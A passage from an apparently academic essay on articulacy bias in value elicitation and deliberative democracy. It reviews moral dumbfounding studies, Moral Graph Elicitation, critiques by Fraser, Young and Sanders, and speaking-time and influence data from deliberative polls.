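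This comparison is closely relevant to Peter because it includes both a production task, in which people compose an answer, and a recognition task, in which they judge answers composed by others. In the recognition task, students endorsed a principle they had only partly stated in the production task. This does not show that they held the principle from the start. A student who had condemned the siblings without knowing why might later have picked the sentence that best explained that judgment. Royzman and colleagues acknowledge that some students may have inferred that the act was harmful from their belief that it was wrong.

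Later work has not brought the rate down to zero either. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) held new interviews about four stories. Participants admitted to having no reasons 17 per cent of the time and made unsupported declarations 9 per cent of the time. When participants at a computer could select a statement admitting that they had no reason, 16 to 20 per cent did. According to the lecture slides, Royzman and colleagues left out the Heinz dilemma, so they could not check whether the incest story leaves people with fewer reasons than an ordinary dilemma does.

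Whether people can give reasons for a moral judgment depends on the topic and the country. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, found that the story about eating human flesh dumbfounded Chinese participants most. Participants in India and in the Middle East and North Africa had the most trouble defending their judgment about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. In Western samples, the incest story dumbfounds people most reliably. People seem to have reasons ready for the questions their society argues about, so someone who can easily explain their views on bus fares may struggle to explain their views on burial.

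In a follow-up that Haidt and Björklund described in 2008, half the participants had to perform an attention task at the same time. These participants became more dumbfounded, but their judgements stayed the same. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2023) also reports that mental load can make people less likely to give reasons. If distraction can make people less able to defend a judgement without changing the judgement itself, then holding a judgement and being able to defend it are at least partly separate.

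These studies all concern taboo acts, and the American ones drew mostly on undergraduates, who get more practice than most people in explaining themselves. Given these limits, the official who reads Peter's "it's just not right" should assume that Peter probably has a reason or value behind it. That assumption will sometimes be wrong, and the official can't tell when from Peter's words alone.

### Asking what a person attends to

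Moral Graph Elicitation tries to avoid the problem by not asking people for principles. Klingefjord and colleagues draw on theories in which a person chooses through a series of small comparisons, keeping or rejecting an option each time by some criterion. What a person pays attention to while choosing therefore reveals their criteria. The paper's final definition of a value is a set of criteria that a person often uses together in similar choices, excluding those that are only means to an end.

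Joe Edelman, one of the designers, defends the approach in a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, *Aligning society with our deepest values and sources of meaning* (2024). He says that looking for values in people's past choices is "a way of reality checking them" and lets people speak about their values with authority. The paper adds that values found this way are harder to make up, because only someone who has lived by a value knows what to look out for. In the trial, 97 per cent of participants arrived at a values card, including some who had started from a slogan such as "Abortion is murder".

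People can probably report what they pay attention to more easily than they can state a principle, because a principle has to cover cases they have never met, whereas they can describe what they noticed on a single evening. Peter may have no view about isolation in general, but he can say that when he walks home he checks whether the kitchen light next door is on.

The trial does not test this, however, because GPT-4 wrote the cards and no comparison group received the same help in stating a principle. A fair test would randomly assign people to the two kinds of question, with the same interviewer, and check whether the gap between more and less articulate participants was smaller for the question about attention.

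Some entries on the cards are also much less concrete than a kitchen light. One card about honesty lists "sensations of openness or constriction" that show whether the speaker fully endorses what they are saying. The interviewer still has to establish that the participant cares about attending to these things for its own sake. The participant must therefore convey why attending to them matters, which is close to what Taylor's strong evaluator needed a vocabulary for.

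### The nurse who notices fear

Even the question about attention can fail with someone who is very good at attending. Imagine a nurse, Marian, who has worked nights on a surgical ward for twenty years. A man due for an operation in the morning tells her he is fine and, for the third time, asks what time it is. She fetches a chair and sits beside him. She does this for patients her colleagues think are calm, and again and again the patients say afterwards that they were terrified.

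If an interviewer asks Marian what principle she follows, she says that she just gets on with the job. If asked what she values, she says that patients come first, which is printed on a poster in the staff room. If asked what she noticed about the man, she says "you can tell". With patience, the interviewer might get her to mention his hands and the clock. But those are signs of fear, and a trainee could learn to spot them and still never fetch a frightened person a chair.

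Marian's conduct alone does not prove that she holds a value, since a colleague might sit with frightened patients because otherwise they ring the bell all night. Taylor's question distinguishes Marian from this colleague. The colleague would be glad to stop noticing the patients' fear if a pill kept the ward quiet, whereas Marian would be horrified to find that she had walked past a terrified man and felt nothing. She can tell the interviewer this without any theory of nursing.

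In discussing how people's intuitions might develop into moral expertise, the philosopher Lacewing argues that intuition and reason are strongly connected if reason is understood broadly. On this view, Marian responds to a good reason, the man's fear, every time she sits down. She would explain this badly to a trainee, but it would be odd to say that she had no reason.

Suppose a language model interviews Marian and drafts a card saying that nobody should have to be frightened alone. She reads it and says "yes, that's it". She might also have said yes if the model had instead drafted a card saying that people should be able to face an operation in their own way. But if a frightened patient turns to the wall and wants to be left in peace, Marian should stay according to the first card and leave according to the second. If she has always left such patients alone, and thinks it right to, the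 second card describes her better and her "yes" to the first was a mistake. If she has never met such a patient and has no inclination either way, neither card described her better before she read one.

### Recording a value and helping to form it

These two possibilities correspond to two views of what an elicitor does. On the recording view, the participant already has the value and the elicitor records it. On the forming view, the value is still partly unsettled when the participant arrives, and the elicitor helps to settle it. Fidelity is the degree to which a statement expresses what the participant values, whoever worded it, and it means something different on each view.

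On the recording view, a card is faithful if it matches what Marian valued before the interview began. Her past conduct, her verdicts on particular cases and the opinions of people who have worked with her are all evidence of what she valued. Her approval of the card is evidence too, but she could approve a card that is wrong. Two competent interviewers working independently should produce cards that agree.

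On the forming view, both cards may be faithful even if they disagree. A faithful card must still fit whatever was already settled, so it could not have Marian leave a frightened man who wants company. Where her view was open, the card must develop her own sense of the matter in a way she can follow and is free to refuse. An interviewer could check this by showing her both cards, with the patient who turns to the wall as an example, and asking which she would rather live by. If she accepted the first card only because it was the one on the screen, the interviewer did not help her form a value.

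Moral Graph Elicitation draws on both views. Klingefjord and colleagues want to "take a snapshot of what humans care about", which suggests recording values that people already hold. But they also report, as a benefit of the method, that participants came away with a better idea of what was important to them. This could mean that participants discovered a value they already held, or that they settled on one during the interview. Edelman likens the search for values to science, in which people try a way of doing something, sense that it falls short and look for a better one. The comparison fits the forming view, provided that an attempt can count as falling short.

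Most people probably have some values that are settled and some that are still forming. Marian's concern for frightened patients was settled long ago, but the question of what to do about the man facing the wall may still be open. The complaint of articulacy bias applies to the settled concern, because the procedure could miss a value she already holds. The open question complicates the complaint. Articulacy bias means that the same value is more or less likely to count depending on a person's skill in expressing it, and Marian may not yet have a settled value to express. If finding words helps to form values, Joan may have settled, through years of writing letters, questions that Peter has never had to face. A researcher who wants to compare them fairly should then match them by what they notice and how they judge particular cases, regardless of how they phrase it.

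On the forming view, the interviewer also has more influence over the result. Suppose a hundred nurses share Marian's settled concern and have no view about the patient who wants to be left alone. The same model interviews all of them and tends to draft the card about not being frightened alone, and every nurse sincerely approves the draft. On the recording view, the hospital has a hundred cards that claim too much. On the forming view, each card might be faithful to the nurse who approved it, but the hospital would be wrong to count the cards as a hundred independent opinions in favour of staying.

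## The argument that reason-giving favours the advantaged

Suppose Peter's concern for his neighbours is as settled as Marian's for frightened patients, and he expresses some of it at a public meeting. Several political theorists argued in the 1990s that he would still be at a disadvantage, because public reasoning suits some people better than others. They mainly criticised an ideal they found in Habermas and other theorists of deliberative democracy, in which citizens set aside differences of rank and decide by the better argument.

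Three American theorists developed the critique. Fraser (1990), in *Rethinking the Public Sphere*, examined the history behind Habermas's ideal. Iris Marion Young criticised the norms of deliberative speech in a 1996 essay, "Communication and the Other", and in her book *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000). Sanders (1997) called her article "Against Deliberation" and proposed a different model of democratic talk. None of them sets out the whole argument in steps, but together their texts support this one:

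1. Public reasoning rewards a certain style of speech.
2. Command of that style follows education, class, gender and race.
3. Listeners take the style as a sign of merit.
4. An equal right to speak does not cancel these differences.
5. So the outcome leans towards what the advantaged want.

### A preferred way of speaking

Young did the most to show that public reasoning rewards one style of speaking. In 1996 she argued that deliberative theorists had modelled discussion on courts, parliaments and scientific debate. Those settings favour speakers who are assertive, move in order from premises to conclusion, and keep their feelings out of it. She complained that such norms "tend falsely to identify objectivity with calm" (quoted in *Deliberation as dispassionate and disembodied*, a course page from Internet: Knowledge and Community). Her later book describes a norm of "articulateness", which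 comes close to making articulacy a condition of being heard. According to Scudder (2015), Young and Sanders agree that a forum open only to rational argument favours those in power, including white men.

Young called this problem internal exclusion. Chambers (2007), in *Public Reason that Speaks to People*, explains that external exclusion keeps people out of the discussion. Internal exclusion affects people who are in the room, when unstated expectations about proper speech lead others to give less weight to what they say. For example, a cleaner who can't attend a council meeting because she works nights is externally excluded, but she is internally excluded if she attends, loses her temper about the bus, and the chair then asks for "constructive contributions".

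Chambers traces the distrust of other styles to the Enlightenment. Kant, for example, described rhetoric as the art of deceiving people with a beautiful illusion. Young replied that calm speech is often rhetorical too. A council officer who says that the evening service "is not financially sustainable" sounds neutral, but he may be defending his own department's budget.

The preference also covers what people talk about. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, a chapter of her 2000 book, Young notes that many deliberative theorists ask citizens to set aside local loyalties and look for a common good. Peter's worry about the woman next door is a local loyalty. The phrase "the isolation of older residents" expresses much the same worry in the general terms expected at a meeting about the common good.

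The usual reply is that deliberative theory has changed. Jane Mansbridge's *The Long Life of Nancy Fraser's "Rethinking the Public Sphere"* lists attention to inequalities within deliberation among four of Fraser's ideas that are now established in the field. Young wanted to widen deliberation, not abandon it, and proposed adding greeting, rhetoric and narrative to argument. Greeting means that participants acknowledge one another before trying to persuade. Rhetoric fits what a speaker says to a particular audience, and narrative conveys what a situation is like to people who have never been in it. Sanders proposed testimony, in which people state their own perspective without having to address a shared problem or seek agreement. Most deliberative theorists now accept some of this, so the charge that they recognise only one style is out of date. Consultation practice may have changed less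 than the theory, and a council may still use the same form it used in 1990, with a box headed "Grounds for objection".

### Where people learn the style

Fraser uses historical evidence to support the link with gender and class. According to the historian Joan Landes, French republicans promoted an austere way of speaking that they considered "rational" and "manly", in deliberate contrast to that of the salons, which had been friendlier to women. The historian Geoff Eley adds that clubs and voluntary associations in France, England and Germany became a training ground for middle-class men preparing to govern. Their manners set them apart from the aristocrats above them and the common people below. Fraser calls this "distinction", a term she takes from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu.

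Bourdieu argues in *Language and Symbolic Power* that schools and state offices establish one way of speaking as the legitimate language, against which people measure every other way. He compares conversation to a market in which the value of the same words depends on who says them and where. Children of educated parents pick up the legitimate language at home, while others have to learn it at school and often only partly succeed. People who cannot speak it well still recognise its authority, so they hesitate or keep quiet in official settings without anyone telling them to. Peter might say nothing at the meeting because he agrees with everyone else that Joan puts things better.

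One of Bourdieu's examples raises a difficulty for Young's remedy. At a ceremony for a poet who wrote in Béarnais, the local language of part of south-west France, the mayor of Pau addressed the crowd in Béarnais, and a newspaper reported that the gesture moved them greatly. Bourdieu explains that the mayor gained credit because everyone knew he also spoke perfect French. A villager who spoke only Béarnais would have gained none. Similarly, even if a forum announces that it welcomes every style, a barrister who speaks plainly may win admiration for it while Peter, speaking just as plainly, does not.

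One answer is that people can learn a style, and listeners can learn to follow several. Fraser herself says that people learn to talk across cultural differences through practice. She also describes "subaltern counterpublics", settings in which members of subordinate groups talk among themselves and find their own words before they address everyone else. Her main example is the American feminist movement, with its journals, bookstores and conferences. The council could offer a few evenings of practice, but Bourdieu's account suggests that closing the gap between Joan and Peter would take much longer, because people who learn a manner late often overdo it.

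The link with gender also depends on what a forum rewards. In an essay for The American Prospect (1990), Mansbridge describes some feminist writers who see women's upbringing as good preparation for turning "I" into "we" and for finding solutions that accommodate suppressed desires. A meeting run as a contest may favour men for the reasons Young gives, but one run to find a workable timetable might not.

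### What listeners take as merit

Sanders most directly supports the claim that listeners misjudge merit. She relies largely on studies of juries, in which women, non-white jurors and poorer jurors spoke less and seldom became foreman. Her explanation is that some citizens lack "epistemological authority", meaning that others don't treat what they say as knowledge, however well they argue. Often neither the listeners nor the speaker notices the prejudice, so nobody can challenge it with an argument.

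Sanders's argument goes further than Young's complaint about style. Suppose a black woman who left school at sixteen has mastered the preferred way of speaking. Young's complaint no longer applies to her, but Sanders would still expect her to get less credit than a white solicitor who says the same thing. Young describes articulacy bias, whereas Sanders also describes what Fricker later called testimonial injustice. Help with wording cannot remove that injustice while listeners can see who is speaking.

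Lupia and Norton (2017) argue in *Inequality is Always in the Room* that listeners interpret people before hearing them speak. They infer age, race and sex from a person's body, and wealth, education or religion from the clothes. Someone who dresses modestly for a meeting may still reveal his wealth by forgetting to take off his Rolex. Listeners interpret a speech about policy towards Israel differently if the speaker wears a kippah or a keffiyeh. The room matters too, since a former prisoner experiences entering a public building differently from a policeman.

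Lupia and Norton add that listeners have little attention to spare. They stop listening when speakers repeat themselves or give offence, and are sometimes busy preparing their own reply. A white woman may be so worried that a black woman will reproach her that she misses what the black woman says. Appearance can occasionally help a disadvantaged speaker, as when Sojourner Truth, who had been a slave, asked an audience whether she was not a woman too. Lupia and Norton argue from examples like these and measure none of the effects. The examples make it plausible that listeners draw such inferences, but don't show how often the inferences change a decision.

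The main reply is that listeners can tell style from quality. Chambers considers it a mistake to think that having good reasons means speaking in a particular way. A listener could therefore work out Peter's reason, restate it in neutral terms and judge it. The critics need this distinction too, because accusing listeners of mistaking style for merit assumes that the two differ. Fraser would object that Peter loses something in the restatement, since taking part means speaking "in one's own voice" and so expressing who one is. That is a loss to Peter, but the council could still learn from the restatement that his neighbours have no way of getting out in the evening.

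Listeners can separate the two, but they don't necessarily do so. In Priest's experiment with rewritten consumer complaints, AI systems came close to separating them, but they were reading facts about banks with no speaker in front of them, which is easier than listening to an angry man in a hall.

### An equal right to speak

In the ideal Habermas described, participants "bracket" their inequalities and speak as if they were equals. Fraser stresses the "as if", because a forum may drop every formal bar on women or the poor while its members still follow rules of style and decorum that mark rank. Bracketing then tends to help the dominant group, because nobody is supposed to mention its advantage. She suggests that participants should usually discuss the inequality openly. She also quotes Mansbridge's remark that subordinate groups sometimes cannot find the words, "and when they do, they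 discover they are not heard". The first problem is an expression gap and the second is an uptake gap.

Fraser takes this further than Young or Sanders does, doubting that people can deliberate as peers, even in principle, in a society made up of dominant and subordinate groups. She thinks equal participation requires rough social equality, though not identical incomes. Young thinks better norms of communication would help even without such equality, and Sanders recommends another kind of talk while the inequality lasts.

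Organisers can go beyond equal turns by recruiting extra members of disadvantaged groups, letting them speak first or for longer, and arranging for them to meet separately beforehand. Pottle also discusses the philosopher James Lindley Wilson's proposal for "deliberative triage", which gives priority to the judgements of disadvantaged speakers and limits the consideration that advantaged speakers receive. Such measures answer the claim that equality in a forum can only be formal. If they work, Peter speaks before Joan, and the chair makes sure that people respond to what he says.

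### When the shared concepts are missing

Pottle argues that such measures leave one inequality in place even if everyone follows them in good faith. This inequality comes from hermeneutical injustice, the lack of shared concepts that once left women without a name for sexual harassment. Sometimes nobody has the concept yet, and sometimes the people affected have one that their listeners don't know. Fraser lists "sexism" and "the double shift" among the terms that feminists invented in their own publications and meetings. Before anyone had coined "the double shift", a woman who did a day's paid work and then all the housework might have written on a council's form only that she was tired. Shortly afterwards, she could have used the term, but the official reading the form might have filed it under working hours.

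Pottle gives the example of a former prisoner in a discussion about criminal justice. Prisoners had almost no say in the public debate that shaped his listeners' ideas, and most of the listeners assume that prison is the natural response to crime. If he wants to question that assumption but uses their terms, he has to argue about how long sentences should be, and if he uses his own terms, they may not understand him, even if they like him and want to. Letting him speak first and giving him ten extra minutes would not give his listeners the concepts they need to understand him.

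Pottle thinks a speaker loses influence when listeners cannot follow his argument, because they rarely act on what they do not understand. He also loses a form of respect, since nobody considers his claim on its own terms. Finally, the group is less likely to take account of his interests, because it starts from other people's idea of his problem.

Pottle doubts that discussion will correct this over time. Drawing on the philosopher Kristie Dotson, Pottle argues that discussion is good at exposing inconsistencies among beliefs that participants already share, but much worse at revealing that they lack a concept. Participants can examine their outlook only with the concepts they already have, and they tend to fit a challenge into the outlook it was meant to disturb. Pottle looks for the remedy outside the forum, in the institutions that spread concepts to millions of strangers. Advertisers,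 for instance, pay most to reach well-off readers, which gives newspapers a reason to choose subjects and explanations that suit those readers. Pottle therefore favours measures such as grants for non-profit news and tax credits for locally owned outlets.

Fraser's examples suggest that talk can do more than this implies. Women arrived at terms such as "sexual harassment" by talking to one another, and the terms later entered public debate. Pottle accepts that separate groups develop concepts this way, and he supports separate discussion before a mixed one. But he argues that the concepts won't reach everyone else unless some institution spreads them. His claim is most convincing for a single event, because fair rules can't be expected to supply in one weekend a concept that took a movement years to develop and spread.

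### Whether stories remove the bias

Accepting stories should help people who have something to tell but cannot build an argument. Peter could manage a story such as "She sits in her kitchen every night." But his listeners have to infer from one woman's evenings that the town has a general problem, and an official who fails to draw that inference may treat the story as a private matter.

Telling a story well also takes skill in choosing details people will remember and knowing when to stop, and Joan may be better at this too. Listeners probably find it easier to sympathise with a narrator who sounds like people they know. Organisers who expect arguments from professionals and stories from everybody else also risk confirming the idea that some people feel rather than think.

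The earlier figures for the town show that the effect can go either way. With 900 fluent and 500 less fluent residents stating a value, the fluent group had 64.3 per cent of the total weight. Suppose all these statements were arguments, and the council now accepts stories as well. If 60 per cent of the 100 silent fluent residents and of the 500 silent less fluent residents tell a story, the numbers stating a value rise to 960 and 800, and the fluent group's share falls to 54.5 per cent.

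Suppose instead that nobody new comes forward, but a vivid story counts twice as much as an argument. If 400 of the 900 fluent residents and 100 of the 500 less fluent ones can tell such a story, the groups' weights become 1,300 and 600, and the fluent group's share rises to 68.4 per cent. Accepting stories reduces the bias when it brings in people who would otherwise have said nothing, but giving stories extra weight can increase the bias when the people telling them were already speaking. To reduce the bias, an organiser could accept a plain anecdote as a complete answer and ask a standard follow-up question about what it shows.

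The philosopher 吳 (2022) similarly concludes in *論審議的多元溝通模式* that rhetoric and narrative can reduce internal exclusion to some extent if they meet minimum standards. Neither helps people who cannot speak. *Disabling Democracy* (2009) points out that the demand for intelligible communication excludes some people because of age or disability, and argues for treating deliberation as something people also do with their bodies. Someone would still have to interpret a participant's movements or presence, and could easily misread them.

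### What the alternatives cost

Even if the advantaged have more influence in a discussion, the outcome need not favour them. As the arithmetic of the bus consultation showed, unequal weight distorts a total only if the groups differ in what they value. The critics must therefore also assume that advantaged and disadvantaged people want different things on the question being discussed. That is likely for rents or policing, but less likely for the colour of the new library.

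Reason-giving's bias towards the advantaged also has to be compared with the biases of other procedures. Fishkin and Mansbridge (2017) observe that elections and referendums mobilise millions of voters amid advertising and attempts to manipulate them. Lobbying takes money and contacts. If people stay silent, officials, who are usually educated themselves, decide based on what they already believe. Lupia and Norton, despite their doubts, acknowledge that societies also settle matters by violence and the orders of oligarchs. An organiser who stops asking for reasons because fluent people have an advantage in giving them may end up with a procedure that favours the rich.

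Small minorities have the most to lose from such a change. Suppose the council plans to replace the evening bus with a minibus that has no ramp, and 12 of the town's 2,000 residents use wheelchairs. Their votes are 0.6 per cent of the total, too few to win. Their only hope is to tell the other residents that wheelchair users won't be able to get on, which may change some votes. Sanders could reply that a reason works only if the majority listens to the person who gives it. Both points are sound, so the people who depend most on giving reasons may also get the least credit for them.

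Organisers can also collect people's reasons without holding a meeting. *Should juries deliberate?* argues that juries should not reach verdicts through unstructured discussion, partly because it destroys the independence of jurors' judgements. One alternative is the Delphi method, in which people answer privately, read an anonymous summary of the other answers and the reasons for them, and then revise their own. Nobody sees a Rolex or hears an accent, which removes much of what Lupia and Norton describe. But everyone has to write, so Peter would have the same difficulty he had with the form.

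### Evidence that would refute the premises

Some of the critique rests on questions of principle that no experiment can settle, such as whether a clear, orderly argument deserves more weight than a muddled one, or whether it is wrong to discount someone even if the overall result is right. But the numbered premises are all claims about how people behave, and evidence could show them to be false.

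To test whether a forum rewards a style, researchers could present the same reason as an orderly argument to some groups and as an indignant remark to others. If both versions changed equally many minds, public reasoning would not reward the orderly style, at least in that setting. If the remark did worse, the researchers should ask the listeners who heard it to restate the reason. Those who restate it correctly but still rate it lower than the other groups did are marking down the style, whereas those who get it wrong may not have understood it. To test Sanders's claim, researchers should keep the wording the same and change the speaker. If speakers of different race, sex and accent received equal credit, that would count against her claim.

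Testing the link between style and social position requires comparing people who hold the same value but come from different backgrounds. If judges who knew nothing about these people rated their statements of that value equally well, the premise would fail. If there were a gap in ratings but it disappeared after an evening's practice, the premise would still hold, but the problem would be easy to fix.

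Fraser's doubt that people can deliberate as peers in an unequal society is harder to test, because a single meeting, good or bad, proves little. But a series of forums in which rank did not predict influence among people who gave the same reasons would be strong evidence against her. If Pottle is right, better rules alone will not help people who lack a shared concept for their experience. To test this, organisers could explain the missing concept in the briefing materials for a random half of the groups. If these people were understood no better in those groups than in the others, the missing concept was probably not what held them back.

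To test the conclusion, researchers would need a record of what participants valued before the discussion, collected by a method that did not depend on how participants worded their answers. They could then check whether the result was closer to the prior values of the advantaged participants than their numbers alone would explain, and whether participants had changed their minds for reasons they still accepted later. A unanimous vote at the end would not refute the critique because, as Lupia and Norton point out, people also agree to things when they are tired or need to get home to feed their children.

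## Who speaks and who is followed in discussion groups

A deliberative poll provides some of the data such a test needs, because organisers privately survey participants' opinions on policies before and after the discussion, though not the values behind those opinions. If the discussion is also recorded, researchers can find out whether advantaged people speak more and in a more approved style, and whether the other participants then move towards their views. Either can happen without the other. For example, Joan could talk about the evening bus for ten minutes without changing anyone's mind.

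### Speaking time in a poll of young Americans

In May 2021, 664 young Americans joined an online deliberative poll called "Shaping Our Future". The organisers recruited most of them through 35 colleges and other places of further study. This was a convenience sample, so the results may not hold for young Americans in general. Participants met in groups of about ten to discuss electoral reform on the first day, and a proposed Civilian Climate Corps and economic inequality on the second. Software moderated the groups. Participants pressed a button to ask to speak, and the platform timed and transcribed what they said.

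A researcher later used the transcripts to measure four things about each participant's speech: seconds spoken, number of turns, number of contributions that contain an argument for or against a proposal, and formality of language. A language-model program identified the contributions with arguments almost as accurately as human coders do. Articles and prepositions raise the formality score, while pronouns, adverbs and negations lower it, so "the cost of the service to the council" would score higher than "I just don't think they should". The score does not measure the quality of the argument.

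The table compares speakers with a baseline participant, a woman of colour studying for a bachelor's degree. In each cell, the first figure is for day one and the second is for day two.

| | Seconds spoken | Turns | Contributions with an argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | +34%, +54% | +27%, +33% | +19%, +33% |
| White participants | +22%, +27% | +22%, +24% | +24%, +22% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | +30%, +54% | +28%, +42% | +20%, +37% |
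| Less education than the baseline | +5%, +26% | +8%, +27% | −5%, +20% |

These differences multiply. On day one, the statistical model predicts 150 seconds of speaking time for a baseline participant who spoke, and 150 × 1.34 × 1.22 × 1.30, or about 319 seconds, for a white man with a degree. On day two, the figures are 145 and 436 seconds. But gender, race and education together account for only 2 or 3 per cent of the variation in speaking time, so most of the variation is between people of the same sex, race and schooling.

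Men scored somewhat higher than women for formal language on both days, and the less educated scored lower on day one. White participants and graduates talked more, but they spoke no more formally than the baseline group, at least by this crude measure. That counts against the idea, central to Young's critique, that social rank enters a discussion through a preferred style of speech.

Less educated participants spoke about 9 per cent less than the baseline group on day one and 17 per cent more on day two, counting silent people as zero. On day one, their odds of saying nothing were 3.8 times those of the baseline group. About 19 per cent of them said nothing, by the model's estimate, compared with 6 per cent of otherwise similar baseline participants. On day two, the difference in silence was too small to distinguish from chance, and the less educated participants who spoke did so for 26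 per cent longer than the baseline group.

The researcher suggests the topics as an explanation, since people without a degree may have more to say about a minimum income or a wealth tax than about ranked-choice voting. A day's practice may also have helped. Or those who had stayed silent may have gone home, since the number of less educated participants fell from 144 to 127 overnight.

The published margins of error for speaking time are too narrow because they come from a Poisson model, which suits counts of separate events and assumes that the variance equals the mean. Seconds of speech come in blocks, since someone who is talking in one second will probably still be talking in the next. On day one the mean was 208 seconds and the variance was about 41,000, roughly 200 times as large. The published range for men's extra speaking time that day is 33 to 36 per cent. A standard rough correction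 for the extra variance widens it to about 16 to 55 per cent. With the same correction, the range for the less educated participants' extra speaking time on day two runs from zero to about 60 per cent. The estimate of their extra turns is more reliable, because turns vary much less than seconds do.

### Older polls with human moderators

The gap between men and women does not appear in every poll. In *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality*, Siu (2017) analysed five American deliberative polls from 2002 to 2005, with 1,474 participants in 99 groups. Men and women did not differ significantly in how long they spoke, how many words they used or how many statements they made. People with higher incomes spoke for longer but less often. In the poll on health care and education, non-white participants spoke for an average of 20 minutes and white participants for 13. These comparisons appear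 to rest on two of the five polls, since the transcripts of the others did not identify individual speakers.

Siu also counted the reasons in participants' statements. For example, "free trade is harmful because it takes away jobs" contains one reason, and "I support free trade" contains none. Groups with more highly educated members gave fewer reasons, and groups with more white members made more statements without reasons. Siu suggests that people with social standing may feel less need to justify themselves. But the counts are for whole groups, so they don't show who gave the reasons, and a group's only graduate may have given most of them.

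### Class and the quality of argument in EuroPolis

In *Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll (EuroPolis)*, Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues (2016) graded what people said instead of counting words. EuroPolis brought 348 EU citizens to Brussels in May 2009 to discuss migration and climate change through interpreters. The researchers coded 944 speeches about migration from 13 of the 25 groups. They recorded which of six things each participant did at least once: give a sophisticated justification, appeal to the common good, show explicit respect for someone else's argument, show respect for migrants, ask a question, or tell a personal story.

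They then combined the six results in the way test designers combine answers to exam questions:

logit(P) = γ(β − α)

P is the chance that a participant reaches a given standard, β is the participant's ability, α is the difficulty of the standard, and γ is how sharply the standard separates able participants from less able ones. The logit of one half is zero, so a participant whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance of reaching the standard. An average participant had a 37 per cent chance of reaching the hardest standard, sophisticated justification, and a 70 per cent chance of reaching the easiest, telling a story. One participant in ten reached all six standards.

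In these groups, the same people tended to do well on every standard. Those who argued best were also the most likely to tell a story, so giving stories more credit probably would not have narrowed the gap between good and poor speakers.

Participants who described themselves as working class scored 0.39 lower on the ability scale, where one unit is roughly the typical spread among participants. Nearly all of this gap came from participants outside Western Europe. Western European working-class participants scored about the same as their better-off compatriots, while the gap was about 0.66 in Southern Europe and 1.02 in Central and Eastern Europe. No working-class participant from Central and Eastern Europe gave a single sophisticated justification. Gerber and colleagues suspect that inexperience with European affairs explains this better than a different culture of speech. The coders read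 many of these speeches in translation, which could simplify an argument, but the results held when the researchers allowed for this. The researchers found no reliable difference between men and women.

Participants rated on a questionnaire how far they agreed that they had kept some thoughts to themselves "for fear of the reactions of others". Those who agreed more strongly tended to have lower ability scores (a correlation of −0.28). The correlation is modest, but it suggests that some of the weaker speakers held back things they had to say.

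### Measuring whether a group follows its advantaged members

To find out whether people follow the advantaged, Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, compare each group's average opinion before and after discussion. They call movement towards the prior view of the advantaged members "domination", and measure it as

D = (A₂ − A₁) × R

where A₁ and A₂ are the group's average opinion before and after, on a scale from 0 to 1. R is +1 if the advantaged members' average started above the group's and −1 if it started below. A positive D means that the group moved the advantaged members' way.

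Even if status has no influence, D should be positive about half the time, because advantaged members are about equally likely to start on either side of the group's average, whichever way the evidence points. Suppose a group's average support for the evening bus is 0.6 and its better-educated members start at 0.7. An expert explains what the service costs, and everyone's support falls by 0.1. The group has moved away from where its better-educated members started. If they had started at 0.5 instead, the same fall would have moved the group towards their starting position, again without anyone deferring to them.

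Even in a fair discussion, opinion need not move towards the views of better-off participants exactly half the time. Luskin and colleagues argue that many people hold views near the neutral midpoint because they have paid little attention to an issue. Learning about it may move them away from the midpoint, towards the views of better-off people who already follow it. But inequality and one-sided media may already have pushed opinion too far towards those views, in which case discussion should move it back. The researchers expected these effects to roughly cancel out.

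Their data cover 2,601 pairs of a group and an issue from 21 deliberative polls, mostly in Britain and the United States. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the group moved towards the views of the advantaged, in their data, in Siu's and in the 2021 poll.

| Advantaged members | Luskin and colleagues | Siu | "Shaping Our Future" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 46.4 | 51.5 | 55.4 |
| Better educated | 44.7 | 54.2 | 48.0 to 50.6 |
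| Higher income | 48.5 | 52.6 | not measured |
| White | not measured | 48.4 | 52.0 |

The 2021 study also combined these categories, and the resulting figures range from 48.0 to 57.8 per cent. The highest, 118 cases out of 204, is for white men with the most education. In 204 tosses, a fair coin would land heads 118 or more times only about once in 70 attempts. But the researcher tried eleven categories, and each group of people supplied three or five cases, so one result like this is not surprising. (The study's table swaps two percentages. For men combined with the two levels of education, 163 cases out of 307 is 53.1 per cent and 249 out of 441 is 56.5 per cent.)

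The movements were also small. In the 21 polls, the average D was never more than 0.015 from zero, even though the typical participant's opinion moved by about 0.2. On average, less educated members moved 0.023 towards the better educated, who moved 0.057 towards them. Some of that convergence would appear even if neither group influenced the other, because opinions that are unusually far apart in one survey tend to be closer in the next.

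D can miss deference altogether. Suppose half a group is advantaged and starts at 0.8, while the other half starts at 0.4. The other half rises to 0.5 purely because the advantaged members sound confident, and the advantaged half drops to 0.6 after hearing an expert. The group's average falls from 0.6 to 0.55, which counts as movement away from the advantaged, even though half the group deferred to them.

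Two studies tested whether the most talkative or most skilled speakers sway the rest of their group. Siu weighted members' prior opinions by how much each member talked, and found that the group's weighted opinion did not significantly predict how individuals' opinions changed. In EuroPolis, the prior views of the most skilled tenth of speakers did not affect the others' final views. Groups that gave better justifications changed their minds more, but in no particular direction.

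The 2021 study compared each person's opinion with that of the most vocal quarter of the group. On six of eight issues, the difference had no clear effect. On ranked-choice voting, people moved towards the vocal members, and on giving vulnerable communities priority in the Climate Corps, they moved away. Less educated participants were more inclined than others to follow the vocal members on a minimum income and a wealth tax, and less inclined on funding for the Climate Corps. Any deference here depends heavily on the subject.

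These results are good evidence that deliberative polls do not routinely move groups towards the views of the advantaged. But the results are less independent than they look, because the 21 polls seem to include most of Siu's five. Siu also helps to run the Stanford centre that organises such polls, and Fishkin, who invented them, co-wrote *Deliberative Distortions?*. None of the studies matched people by the values they held, so none measures articulacy bias itself.

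### Groups that have to decide together

Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, studied groups that had to reach a decision together, unlike participants in a deliberative poll. They put 470 people into 94 unmoderated groups of five and told participants they would later earn money from a task. Each group had to choose the fairest rule for sharing out the earnings, such as letting everyone keep their own or guaranteeing a minimum. Discussions lasted 25 minutes on average and ended in a secret ballot. The researchers randomly varied the number of women in each group and whether the decision needed a majority or a unanimous vote.

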